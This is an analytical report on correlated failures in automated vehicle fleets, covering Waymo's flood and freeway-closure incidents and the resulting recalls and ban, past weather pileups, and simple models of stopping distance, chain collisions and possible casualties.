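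Waymo appeared not to have filed a final remedy by the end of November. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions a software update after the San Antonio incident, but the federal filing describes only operating limits and map changes. Waymo may have improved the software since then without amending the recall report, so the missing filing doesn't prove the cars still behaved as they had in April.

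On November 18, a storm dropped 58.7 millimetres of rain on downtown San Francisco, the most for the date since 1918 and nearly as much as the city usually gets in all of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo said that it had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars in service. It suspended the rest at about 11 a.m. The mayor said that at least five Waymos still got stuck on flooded streets.

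One Waymo robotaxi stopped at Oak and Cole Streets in the lane with the shallowest water, blocking traffic that might have used it. Another stood disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. A passenger told the San Francisco Chronicle that her car had stopped in a flooded intersection and that staff needed half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. Waymo restored service the next day.

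These cars made roughly the opposite mistake to the San Antonio car, which drove on when it should have stopped. Waymo may have made its software more cautious after the spring floods, but the San Francisco streets may also have been slower than the roads covered by the recall, and water may have disabled some of the cars. The fix depends on why the cars stopped. If the software stopped them, a better version could direct them to higher ground before they enter the water. Any disabled by the water had probably driven in too deep, as in April.

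Waymo paused its Bay Area service early on November 23, before the next storms, instead of waiting for cars to get stuck. The company said it wanted to keep transit corridors clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times. The city was also preparing for coastal flooding from unusually high tides. Pausing earlier was an improvement over the previous week, but it meant those storms provided no evidence of whether the cars had become better at handling floods.

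### Repeated entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's entries into freeway construction zones are the clearest evidence of clustering, because its filings give dates and counts for the same kind of mistake. One Waymo drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026. Five did the same on April 19. On May 18, seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's recall file.

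Those 13 entries fell on only three dates. If 13 independent entries were equally likely on any of the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, the chance that they would all fall on three dates or fewer would be about one in 26 billion. This rules out an even spread over time, but it doesn't show how much of the clustering came from the software, because a closure is in place only at certain times and every Waymo on that stretch of freeway then encounters the same signs and cones. Waymo also mentioned other events without saying how many there were or when they happened.

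The cars also faced different conditions each time. In Phoenix they missed signs at ramps, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones from the next lane. After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures. Those measures did not prevent the seven entries in California a month later. A fix for planned closures would help little if the main problem was that cars misread the cones or gave them too low a priority.

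Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, the day after the Bay Area entries. According to NHTSA's file, the company began installing new software on June 16, began resuming freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to freeways to July. The dates may differ because Waymo drove without passengers at first.

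On November 5, more than four months after the fleet received the new software, three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while the patrol cleared debris from the road. Officers had to block its path with their cruisers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost of a news article. If the car had gotten past them, it could have driven into the debris.

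California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from all state freeways on November 11. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest construction zone incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban has no end date, and to have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards.

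Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the same day as the ban, according to Kelety. This was sensible because the fault probably wasn't specific to California, but it came six days after the Burlingame entries, whereas in May the company had restricted freeway driving within a day. Waymo said the entries on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and it continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

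The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with three cars entering the same closure on one day. The company could still be right that such entries had become rare. If its cars had passed thousands of closures since the summer, three entries might be a large improvement on the spring. The new software evidently left some shared weakness in place, but the number of entries alone doesn't show how large that weakness was.

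In late November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering its full driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The hand-signal fault matters especially in storms and power cuts, when police often direct traffic by hand. The freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes and had no final fix yet, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), which is an article on a small technology site, not the filing itself.

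### No weather pileup, and few exposure counts

None of these events was a severe-weather pileup, and neither Waymo's recall filings nor the reported grounds for California's freeway ban attribute one to an automated fleet. According to Freedom Bunker, a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix on November 16 sent three people to hospital. Nobody had established who was at fault, and no link to weather was reported. The Tesla crashes in fog, glare and dust were separate incidents in cars supervised by people.

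The absence of a pileup is only weak evidence of safety, because Waymo's fleet has had few chances to cause one in fog or snow. Waymo began public freeway rides in late 2025, suspended them for part of 2026 and offered them mostly in places where snow is rare. It also took cars off the road during some of the worst storms. A good record on city streets doesn't show how the fleet would perform on freeways in such weather.

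In most known cases, cars stopped in the wrong place or entered a road they should have avoided. The table lists the number of cars or stops known in each case, and whether anyone has published how many cars were exposed to the same conditions.

| Date | Place and event | Known failures | Cars exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 20, 2025 | San Francisco, power cut | 1,593 stops | 829 in the area |
| Mar 31, 2026 | Wuhan, system failure | At least 100 cars | Fleet of over 500, number on the road unknown |
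| Apr 11 | Phoenix, closed freeway | 1 car | Unknown |
| Apr 19 | Phoenix, closed freeway | 5 cars | Unknown |
| Apr 20 | San Antonio, flood | 1 car | Unknown |
| May 18 | Bay Area, closed freeway lanes | 7 cars | Unknown |
| May 20 and nearby dates | Atlanta, floods | At least 2 cars | Unknown |
| Nov 5 | US 101, closed freeway lanes | 3 cars | Unknown |
| Nov 18 | San Francisco, flood | At least 5 cars | Reduced fleet, size unknown |

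The best exposure figure comes from the power cut, but it isn't enough to estimate ρ, the correlation between failures in the same event. Waymo didn't say how many of the 829 cars had a stop, and one car could have had ten while another had none. The total also includes stops in ordinary traffic, so researchers would need the total from a normal Saturday to work out how many the power cut added.

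For the construction zones, the missing counts could change the estimate of ρ by a factor of ten. Suppose ten Waymos passed each of 100 similar closures, and seven of them drove into one closure but none drove into the others. Comparing pairs of cars at each closure, as described earlier, gives a ρ of about 0.66. If 100 cars had passed each closure instead, the same seven entries would give a ρ of about 0.06. Adding 900 closures with no entries would barely change either value of ρ but would cut the average failure rate by 90%. Researchers therefore need to know how many cars passed the closure where the failures happened and how many similar closures had no failures.

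It isn't clear from Waymo's filing whether the seven Bay Area cars entered one closure within minutes or several closures over a whole night. Waymo might have been able to warn the later cars after the first mistake if they arrived an hour apart, but it would have had almost no time to intervene if they arrived together.

Operators have most of this information in their logs but publish little of it. At a conference in January 2026, Waymo treated its stoppage figures for the power cut as confidential. It released the totals three weeks later but did not give up its claim to keep similar data private. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the March hearing to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had per car. San Francisco has asked the state to make the number, duration and location of stops public. Those figures would help the city plan for emergencies,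 but they would not include the cars that passed the same places without stopping.

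## How does a pileup grow, and what do automated vehicles change?

Nobody has yet traced a severe-weather pileup to an automated fleet, so the evidence on how pileups grow comes from those involving human drivers. Many begin with a minor crash or a slow vehicle. They become large because traffic keeps arriving too fast to stop within the distance drivers can see, or because the road is too slippery to stop on.

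### Fort Worth, February 2021

On February 11, 2021, 130 vehicles crashed on an icy stretch of Interstate 35 West in Fort Worth, Texas, and six people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Multivehicle Crash in Icy Conditions on Interstate 35 West* (2023).

The vehicles were in two southbound toll lanes on an elevated section of road, with continuous concrete barriers on both sides. The speed limit was 75 mph. Temperatures had been below freezing for 36 hours, and light freezing rain and mist had fallen overnight. The company that maintained the road had sprayed it with brine about 44 hours earlier. One of its crews drove past northbound at about 5:15 a.m. and noticed no moisture. Electronic signs warned drivers to use caution because of ice, but didn't give a safe speed.

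At about 6:04 a.m., a vehicle slid into the barrier, and several others soon did the same. Nine minutes later, a tractor-trailer hit some of the disabled vehicles and stopped, blocking the lanes. Arriving drivers then could not get through, and the barriers kept them from leaving the road. The wreckage eventually covered 1,100 feet. Judging by police figures, it contained 114 passenger vehicles and 16 tractor-trailers. Six people died, four in their vehicles and two who were struck after getting out onto the road. Another 36 people went to hospital, according to the NTSB's *Deficient Monitoring of Icy Roads, Speeding, Leads to I-35W Multi-Vehicle Crash* (2023).

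The pileup was still growing 20 minutes after the first impact, when a camera in another truck recorded the truck's approach. Stopped traffic came into view at 6:23:51. The truck began to slide 12 seconds later and hit the queue three seconds after that, although the driver was under the speed limit. In the minute before the collision, the truck had not exceeded 66 mph, and no one had overtaken it. Its display read 47 mph when the slide began, but the reading lagged by about three seconds.

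The road's design met the usual standard for sight distance. A truck driver coming over the crest before the crash site could see about 994 feet ahead, more than the recommended minimum of 866 feet for that speed and slope. But that minimum is based on a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at about 3.4 metres per second squared (m/s²), and braking that hard is impossible on ice. If the ice allowed only 1 m/s² on level ground, the 3 percent downhill slope would reduce that to about 0.7 m/s². A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds could then stop within 994 feet only from 44 mph or less.

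The NTSB named the ice as the probable cause and the company's poor monitoring of the road as a contributing factor. It also concluded that drivers made the outcome worse by going too fast for the conditions. According to its report, slower driving would have made the impacts less severe and given drivers more time to react, possibly enough to avoid the wreckage. Police cited no one for speeding or for driving too fast for the conditions. Federal data in the NTSB report suggest the problem is common. Speeding, which includes driving too fast for the conditions, was a factor for 42 percent of drivers in fatal collisions on icy roads, compared with 19 percent on dry ones.

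### Pileups in dust, fog and smoke

On May 1, 2023, dust blew across Interstate 55 in central Illinois. According to the state police's preliminary account, vehicles crashed in both directions at about the same time, within a two-mile stretch (Miller, 2023, *I-55 reopens after dust storm causes fatal crashes*). The crashes involved 72 vehicles and killed seven people (Horng, 2023, *Illinois dust storm pile-up crash on I-55 involving 72-vehicles leaves 7 dead*). A northbound crash can't physically block the southbound lanes, so the dust probably started at least two chains of collisions independently. Daniel Tong, who studies dust storms at George Mason University, said that fine particles also settle on the road and lengthen the distance a car needs to stop.

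The Louisiana pileup of October 23, 2023, also on Interstate 55, was larger. Fog mixed with smoke from marsh fires over an elevated section of the road, and at least 168 vehicles crashed. FOX Weather's *Louisiana super fog death toll lowered after extensive investigation into fiery pileup* (2023) reports that seven people died, one fewer than police had earlier counted. A passenger told the broadcaster that she could see some way ahead until her car reached the elevated section, where visibility dropped to nothing and they "hit a wall of taillights". Another witness, quoted by TribLive, heard the sound of metal grow fainter with each second and realised the collisions were moving back up the road, away from him.

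One of the seven had stopped without hitting anyone after smaller crashes blocked the road ahead, but he couldn't get out of the lane. A truck weighing about 80,000 pounds then reached the scene at around 60 mph and killed him, according to Louisiana State Police's *Driver Arrested for Negligent Homicide After Deadly I-55 Crash* (2024).

A pileup near Pueblo, Colorado, on February 17, 2026, started with a slow vehicle. In blowing dust, a pickup with a trailer was traveling at 15 to 20 mph in a 75 mph zone when an SUV hit it from behind, according to the state patrol's preliminary findings in KRDO's *Colorado State Patrol releases update on fatal dust storm crash*. The SUV spun and stopped in the left lane. A tractor-trailer slowed, and a second pickup sideswiped it. The second pickup also hit the first, which had pulled onto the shoulder. The SUV and the tractor-trailer blocked the road,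 and at least 14 more vehicles crashed as a result. In all, 36 vehicles crashed and five people died, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

| Pileup | Hazard | Vehicles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth, February 2021 | Ice | 130 | 6 |
| Illinois, May 2023 | Dust | 72 | 7 |
| Louisiana, October 2023 | Fog and smoke | At least 168 | 7 |
| California, January 2026 | Fog | 59 | 0 |
| Colorado, February 2026 | Dust | 36 | 5 |

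Only one of the ten people injured in the California pileup, on Highway 99, had more than minor injuries, according to AccuWeather's *Dense fog triggers massive Highway 99 pileup in California, injuring 10* (2026). The number of vehicles in a pileup is therefore a poor guide to the number of deaths. The speed of each impact and whether a heavy truck or a fire is involved probably matter more. No official account attributes any crash in the table to an automated driving system.

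### What speed is safe?

A driver can avoid a stationary obstacle by stopping within the distance at which it becomes visible:

v·t + v² / (2a) ≤ S

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the deceleration and S the sight distance. The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. For an automated vehicle, t is the delay between the sensors receiving a signal from the obstacle and the brakes responding, and S is the range at which the system reliably detects obstacles, which weather can shorten. Solving for the highest safe speed gives:

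v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aS)

Suppose visibility is 50 metres and a vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², which is firm braking on a wet road. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can safely travel at about 54 km/h (33 mph). An automated vehicle that reacts in 0.5 seconds can safely travel at about 65 km/h (40 mph). On ice, with braking at 1 m/s², the safe speeds fall to about 31 km/h (19 mph) for the driver and 34 km/h (21 mph) for the automated vehicle.

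Reacting a second faster adds 11 or 12 km/h to the speed from which a vehicle can stop in time on the wet road, but only 3 km/h on ice, because braking takes up most of the stopping distance there. At 31 km/h on ice, the human driver covers 13 metres before braking and 37 metres while braking, and a faster reaction can shorten only the 13 metres. An automated vehicle that relies on its quick reactions to maintain speed on an icy road will crash much as a person would.

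A longer detection range helps more. If radar let the vehicle reliably detect a stopped truck at 100 metres instead of 50, its safe speed would rise from 34 to 49 km/h on ice and from 65 to 95 km/h on the wet road. However, human drivers who follow the tail lights of a vehicle doing 95 km/h could end up driving too fast for the distance they can see.

Most drivers slow down in fog, but not enough. On a 12-mile stretch of highway in Virginia with a history of fog pileups, a speed study cited by the NTSB found that drivers' average speeds fell when visibility was low but remained above the safe speed for the distance they could see. On Highway 99, visibility was 100 to 200 feet (about 30 to 60 metres). For a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², the safe speed would have been 38 to 60 km/h (24 to 37 mph), and few people drive that slowly on a highway.

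Braking barely helps drivers who go much faster than that. At 65 mph with 50 metres of visibility, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds has 6 metres left when braking starts and hits the obstacle at 63 mph. An automated vehicle that reacts in half a second would hit it at 53 mph, with about 30 percent less energy, but the crash would still be very serious.

### From one crash to a chain

In ordinary traffic, drivers follow at distances much shorter than their full stopping distance. This usually works because the car ahead needs room to stop too. If both cars are travelling at 54 km/h and brake equally hard, the second driver needs a gap of only about 22 metres, the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. But if the first car hits a stopped truck, it stops almost instantly, and the second driver needs nearly 50 metres, so a normal gap can suddenly be too short.

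Delays also add up along a line of cars. If fog hides everything except the vehicle directly ahead, the fourth driver can't react until the third has braked, and the third has to wait for the second. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) gives this growing delay as a reason the first following driver may avoid a crash while drivers further back do not.

*Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (2017) gives a simple formula for the effect. Suppose the first vehicle in a lane stops dead, all gaps equal b, and each driver reacts a time t after the driver ahead. The nth vehicle behind has n gaps in which to stop, but its driver also starts braking n reaction times late. It crashes if:

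n·b < v² / (2a) + n·v·t

So vehicles crash as long as n is less than [v² / (2a)] / (b − v·t). The table applies this formula to a line of vehicles 55 metres apart, unless stated otherwise. The speeds and gaps are illustrative.

| Speed, reaction time and gap | Crashes at 4 m/s² | Crashes on ice, 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h, 1.5 s | 4 | 17 |
| 90 km/h, 0.5 s | 1 | 7 |
| 90 km/h, 1.5 s, gaps of 110 m | 1 | 4 |
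| 45 km/h, 1.5 s | 0 | 2 |

On ice, quick reactions help a line of vehicles more than they help a single vehicle, because each second saved also benefits everyone further back. But doubling the gap (third row) requires no new technology and does better on ice than the second row. Halving the speed does best. If drivers follow so closely that they cover the whole gap before reacting, the formula gives no upper limit on the pileup's size, and every vehicle crashes until traffic stops arriving. The 2017 study mentions a 259-car pileup on a German autobahn in 2009 as a sign that such long chains are realistic.

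### Adding automated vehicles to the chain

An even simpler model is enough to show what correlated failures would do. Let q be the chance that an arriving vehicle hits the vehicles already there, and suppose the chain ends when one stops in time. The chance that the chain reaches at least k vehicles is q^(k−1), so the expected number of vehicles, including the first, is:

1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

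Chains lengthen quickly as q approaches 1. A q of 0.8 gives an average of 5 vehicles, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.95 gives 20. For the average to reach 130, the number of vehicles in the Fort Worth pileup, q would have to be above 0.99.

Suppose that human drivers have a q of 0.8 in a dense fog bank, and that 20 percent of the traffic consists of automated vehicles from one fleet. If these vehicles work well, with a q of 0.3, the average q is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.70, and the average chain shrinks from 5 vehicles to 3.3. If they all fail to detect the obstacle and crash, the average q is 0.84 and the average chain grows from 5 vehicles to 6.3. The next table extends this to larger shares of automated vehicles. The last column gives the proportion of pileups in which the whole fleet would have to fail for the average chain to be as long as with human drivers alone.

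| Automated share | Chain if they work | Chain if all fail | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 | 6.3 | 57% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 10 | 36% |
| 80% | 1.7 | 25 | 14% |

On these numbers, a small automated fleet would shorten the average pileup even if it failed completely half the time. A large fleet would have to fail much less often to do the same, because few human drivers would be left to stop the chain of collisions when it failed.

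Automated vehicles can also make pileups shorter on average while making very long ones more common. Suppose 80 percent of vehicles are automated and all of them fail together in one pileup out of ten. The average chain would have 4 vehicles, compared with 5 with human drivers alone. But about 4.6 percent of pileups would reach 20 vehicles, roughly three times the 1.4 percent among human drivers. If only 20 percent of vehicles were automated, with the same failure rate, about 0.5 percent of pileups would reach that length, which is lower than with human drivers alone.

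These results depend on invented values of q, and the model is crude. Its worst assumption is that a vehicle that stops in time ends the chain. The man who stopped safely in Louisiana became the next obstacle, and the truck behind him had to stop in time too. If every arriving vehicle faces the same risk whether or not the one before it stopped, the number of crashes depends mostly on how many vehicles arrive before someone closes the road. With 100 arrivals, about 80 would crash if humans drove them all. With a 20 percent automated share, about 70 would crash if the automated vehicles worked and 84 if they all failed, a much smaller difference than in the original model.

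The model has only one lane. On a real freeway, a driver may swerve around the wreck, or swerve into someone else and block a second lane. The model also treats a tractor-trailer like any other vehicle, though a truck takes longer to stop, hits harder and can block the whole road. Even a truck that hasn't crashed can raise the risk. In *Simulation study of traffic accidents in bidirectional traffic models* (2009), adding one heavy vehicle to a lane considerably increased the risk of rear-end collisions, even in light traffic.

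A fixed q also leaves out the gaps between vehicles and any warnings drivers receive. A driver who arrives thirty seconds after the last crash has a better chance of stopping in time than one who arrives two seconds after it, and brake lights, police or a dashboard message may prompt people to slow down before they can see the wreck. So q changes from vehicle to vehicle. *Risk of Cascading Collisions in Network of Vehicles with Delayed Communication* (2023) models one cause of this variation in a platoon, a line of vehicles that keep set distances from each other. It calculates how a known collision between one pair changes the risk for the other pairs, whereas a fixed q treats each new arrival as unaffected by what happened before.

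### What recent experiments found

Real or simulated traffic would be a better test than a formula, but recent experiments seldom mix automated vehicles with human drivers in fog or snow. The closest evidence comes from studies of other situations.

*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) tested 63 people in a driving simulator with varying shares of automated trucks. In 241 drives, they had 113 rear-end conflicts with the vehicle ahead, 44 percent of which coincided with a logged contact. The estimated rate stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 conflicts per 100 kilometres whatever the trucks' share, a difference easily explained by chance. Most conflicts occurred where merging traffic weaves between lanes. Some evidence suggested that the layout of the trucks' dedicated lane mattered more than their number, but the study presents this only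 as a hypothesis.

In this experiment, drivers didn't run into the vehicle ahead more often when more of the trucks were automated, which is mildly reassuring. But with only 113 conflicts, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Following traffic past a ramp is also very different from reacting to a truck that has stopped in fog.

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated a remotely driven car stopping unexpectedly in front of a human driver in city traffic. When the car lost its connection to the person steering it, it braked immediately to a standstill. If the following driver took 2.5 seconds to react, the cars collided in 86 percent of the selected scenarios. With other settings, the rate was about 10 percent. Gentler braking by the car in front also reduced collisions.

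The researchers preselected the scenarios, so the 86 percent isn't a forecast for city streets, but the range from 10 to 86 percent suggests that the safety of an emergency stop depends heavily on the driver behind. Most robotaxis drive themselves, so they need not brake when they lose their connection. But if a fleet's software made its vehicles stop abruptly when they lost their connection, a storm that cut off a mobile network could stop many of them at once.

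### Slowing down is safer than stopping

An automated vehicle can shorten a pileup in two ways. It avoids becoming another wreck by obeying the stopping condition, and it holds back the traffic in its lane by driving slowly. Cars behind a robotaxi doing 40 mph in fog will reach the crash site more slowly than they otherwise would, if their drivers don't overtake.

The Pueblo pileup shows the danger of this. The first pickup's driver may have chosen a sensible speed for the dust, but the SUV behind was going much faster. The stopping condition applies to the difference in speed when a driver comes up behind a moving vehicle. With 50 metres of visibility, a 1.5-second reaction and braking at 4 m/s², a driver can avoid a vehicle up to 33 mph slower. So if most people are doing 60 mph in such fog, an automated vehicle doing 40 mph leaves them enough room to slow down, but one doing 20 mph does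 not.

Driving at even 20 mph is much better than stopping. In the same fog, a driver approaching at 60 mph will hit a vehicle moving at 20 mph with a speed difference of about 26 mph, but will hit a stopped vehicle at about 57 mph. Impact energy is proportional to the square of the speed difference, so the collision with the stopped vehicle involves nearly five times as much energy. On ice, the safe speed difference falls to about 19 mph, so a sudden drop in speed is riskier there too.

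This is a problem for automated vehicles because their minimal risk condition is a stop, and a vehicle stopped in a live freeway lane is the obstacle that drivers behind are least able to avoid. The robotaxis that stopped on Wuhan's ring roads became such obstacles in ordinary evening traffic.

Drivers run into stationary traffic even when they can see well. The NTSB's *Multivehicle End-of-Queue Crash on Interstate 20* (2025) describes a crash involving a truck at the end of a queue in Texas in June 2025, in clear weather and on a dry road. Its *Multivehicle End-of-Queue Crash on Interstate 95* (2026) describes one in Virginia in May 2026, in which a motorcoach hit several vehicles at the end of a queue for roadworks and five people died. Both accounts date from early in the investigations. A single stopped car in fog is likely to be more dangerous than a queue on a clear day, since the driver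 behind sees it later and has less reason to expect it.

Pulling onto the shoulder is better than stopping in a lane, but it doesn't remove the risk, as the Pueblo pickup shows. Tong advises drivers who have pulled off the road in thick dust to leave their blinkers off, because others may follow the lights and hit them from behind. An automated vehicle that always turns on its hazard lights when it stops would go against this advice. But an unlit car in a traffic lane is even harder to avoid, so the vehicle's use of lights would need to depend on where and why it stopped.

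The number of vehicles that stop matters as much as where they stop. Suppose a lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, or one every three seconds, and each has a one in 200 chance of hitting a robotaxi that has stopped in fog. If the robotaxi stays there for two minutes, 40 vehicles will reach it, and the chance that at least one hits it is about 18 percent. If ten robotaxis stop in separate places for two minutes each, the chance of at least one collision is about 87 percent. Robotaxis in a fleet that uses a single visibility threshold could make all ten stops within minutes of each other, and some of the vehicles arriving behind them might belong to the same fleet and have the same trouble seeing.

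## How many casualties could a fleet-wide failure cause?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people would be killed or injured if a whole fleet's perception failed in a storm. The closest work is *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which examines how much an assessor should trust a fleet's record over millions of miles when its failures may be correlated. It deals with failures per mile, not casualties. Anyone estimating casualties has to assume most of the inputs, but even a rough calculation shows which missing input matters most.

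### An estimate from six factors

The expected number of deaths per year is:

D = S · N · p · c · V · d

Let S be the number of severe storms a year, N the number of vehicles exposed in each storm, and p the chance that an exposed vehicle fails. Let c be the chance that a failure starts or adds to a pileup, V the number of vehicles in a pileup, and d the number of deaths per vehicle involved. A vehicle fails if it stops in a live lane or doesn't brake for an obstacle. With driver assistance, this counts as a failure only if the driver doesn't correct the mistake in time.

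We can estimate V and d from documented pileups. The five severe-weather pileups from Fort Worth to Colorado involved at least 465 vehicles and killed 25 people, an average of 93 vehicles per pileup (V) and 0.054 deaths per vehicle (d). Deaths per pileup ranged from zero to seven and averaged five. These pileups made the news because they were large or deadly, so a typical pileup is probably smaller.

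Freeway figures would be much too high for city streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted about 900,000 drivers in police-reported crashes away from freeways in four urban areas. About 4,900 of them were in fatal crashes, which suggests roughly 0.005 deaths per vehicle involved. The robotaxi scenario uses that value and assumes three vehicles per collision.

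| Input | Robotaxis on city streets | Driverless trucks on one freeway corridor | Driver assistance in regional storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms a year (assumed) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Vehicles exposed per storm (assumed) | 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a vehicle fails (assumed) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that a failure starts or feeds a pileup (assumed) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
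| Vehicles per pileup | 3 (assumed) | 93 | 93 |
| Deaths per vehicle involved | 0.005 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Deaths a year, central estimate | 0.03 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Deaths a year, range | 0.001 to 0.6 | 0.006 to 3 | 0.1 to 40 |

The robotaxi fleet is a little smaller than Waymo's around San Francisco. Ten failures per storm is about twice the number of Waymo cars known to have got stuck in the November flood, when Waymo had already taken some cars off the road. Aurora would have 50 trucks within weeks if it kept to its production plan, but no public data support a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 or any other value.

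The estimate for driver assistance starts from Tesla's 1.74 million FSD subscriptions. If a storm covered 3 percent of those cars, and 4 percent of the cars under it were on a freeway with the system on, about 2,000 would be exposed. A failure chance of 1 in 5,000 would then give eight failures a year. That is broadly in line with NHTSA's investigation, which covered nine crashes by March 2026, including a fatal one in late 2023.

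The ranges also depend on judgement. Suppose the true failure chance could be ten times higher or lower than the assumed value, the chance of a pileup four times, deaths per pileup three times, and the numbers of storms and exposed vehicles twice. If these errors are independent, they combine as follows, where k is the factor for each input:

combined factor = 10^√(Σ (log₁₀ k)²)

Each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of about 21. Most of this uncertainty comes from the chance of failure. Knowing that chance exactly would reduce the factor to about 8, while knowing the chance of a pileup exactly would reduce it only to 15. The other inputs matter less.

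The top of each range is also much further from the central estimate than the bottom is. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average over the range is nearly six times the central estimate, which for driver assistance would mean about 11 deaths a year instead of two.

The number of deaths depends heavily on the type of road. With the freeway values for V and d, the robotaxi scenario would produce ten deaths a year instead of 0.03. On city streets, a greater danger may be that stalled robotaxis delay an ambulance, which the formula leaves out.

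### One very bad storm

The same inputs can be used to estimate deaths from a single fleet-wide failure, which an annual average doesn't show. If all 1,000 robotaxis failed in one storm, the estimate would be about 0.3 deaths, with a range of 0.04 to 2. If all 50 trucks failed, it would be about 13 deaths, with a range of 2 to 80.

For driver assistance, the number of deaths depends on how many drivers correct the software's failure in time. If the software fails in all 2,000 cars and one driver in 50 doesn't correct it in time, 40 failures would go uncorrected and about ten people would die, with a range of 1 to 100. If no driver intervened, the formula would give 500 deaths, but it assumes 100 separate pileups of 93 vehicles each, and many of the failing cars would actually end up in the same pileups.

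Injuries would outnumber deaths. In Fort Worth, six people went to hospital for each person who died.

### When correlation adds deaths

In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, correlated and independent failures both averaged one per storm. If every failure causes the same average number of deaths, a, then the expected number of deaths is the same too:

E[aX] = a·N·p

The correlation ρ doesn't appear in this equation. Ten failures in one storm kill as many people on average as one failure in each of ten storms, as long as the failures don't affect each other.

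They do affect each other when vehicles fail close together on the same road. If one automated car stops in fog and the next one doesn't detect it, the result is worse than if the two had failed in different towns. Suppose each pair of vehicles that fail on the same stretch of road adds b deaths on average. X failures make X(X−1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of deaths becomes:

E[deaths] = a·N·p + b · [N(N−1)/2] · [p² + ρp(1−p)]

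The last bracket is the chance that two given vehicles both fail, which rises with ρ. If 20 vehicles pass through one fog bank, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, and a and b are both 0.05, the expected number of deaths is 0.011 when failures are independent. It nearly doubles to 0.020 when ρ is 0.1, and is almost ten times as high, at 0.105, when the vehicles always fail together.

Clustering can also save lives. A car that stops behind wrecks already blocking a road may do little harm, while the same car stopped alone on an open freeway could have started another pileup. Clustering is more likely to add deaths when automated vehicles make up much of the traffic, as in the chain model.

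### Comparison with ordinary road deaths

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts US road deaths in 2025 at about 36,640, 6.7 percent fewer than in 2024. Deaths in the first quarter of 2026 were an estimated 7,770, down 4.3 percent from a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). Even 40 deaths a year, the top of the range for driver assistance, would be about 0.1 percent of the 2025 total.

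It is more useful to compare the deaths a fleet might cause in storms with those it prevents the rest of the time. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

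Independent researchers also find large reductions, though they rely on Waymo for the mileage. Teoh and colleagues read company reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than human drivers' rate. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

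Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance.

Empty cars explain part of the gap in injuries. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the study by Teoh and colleagues had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that covers all operators, compared driverless and human-driven vehicles by the share of their crashes that caused an injury, and attributed about 42 percent of the difference to occupancy. Having fewer people on board also helps in a pileup, but that benefit doesn't come from better driving.

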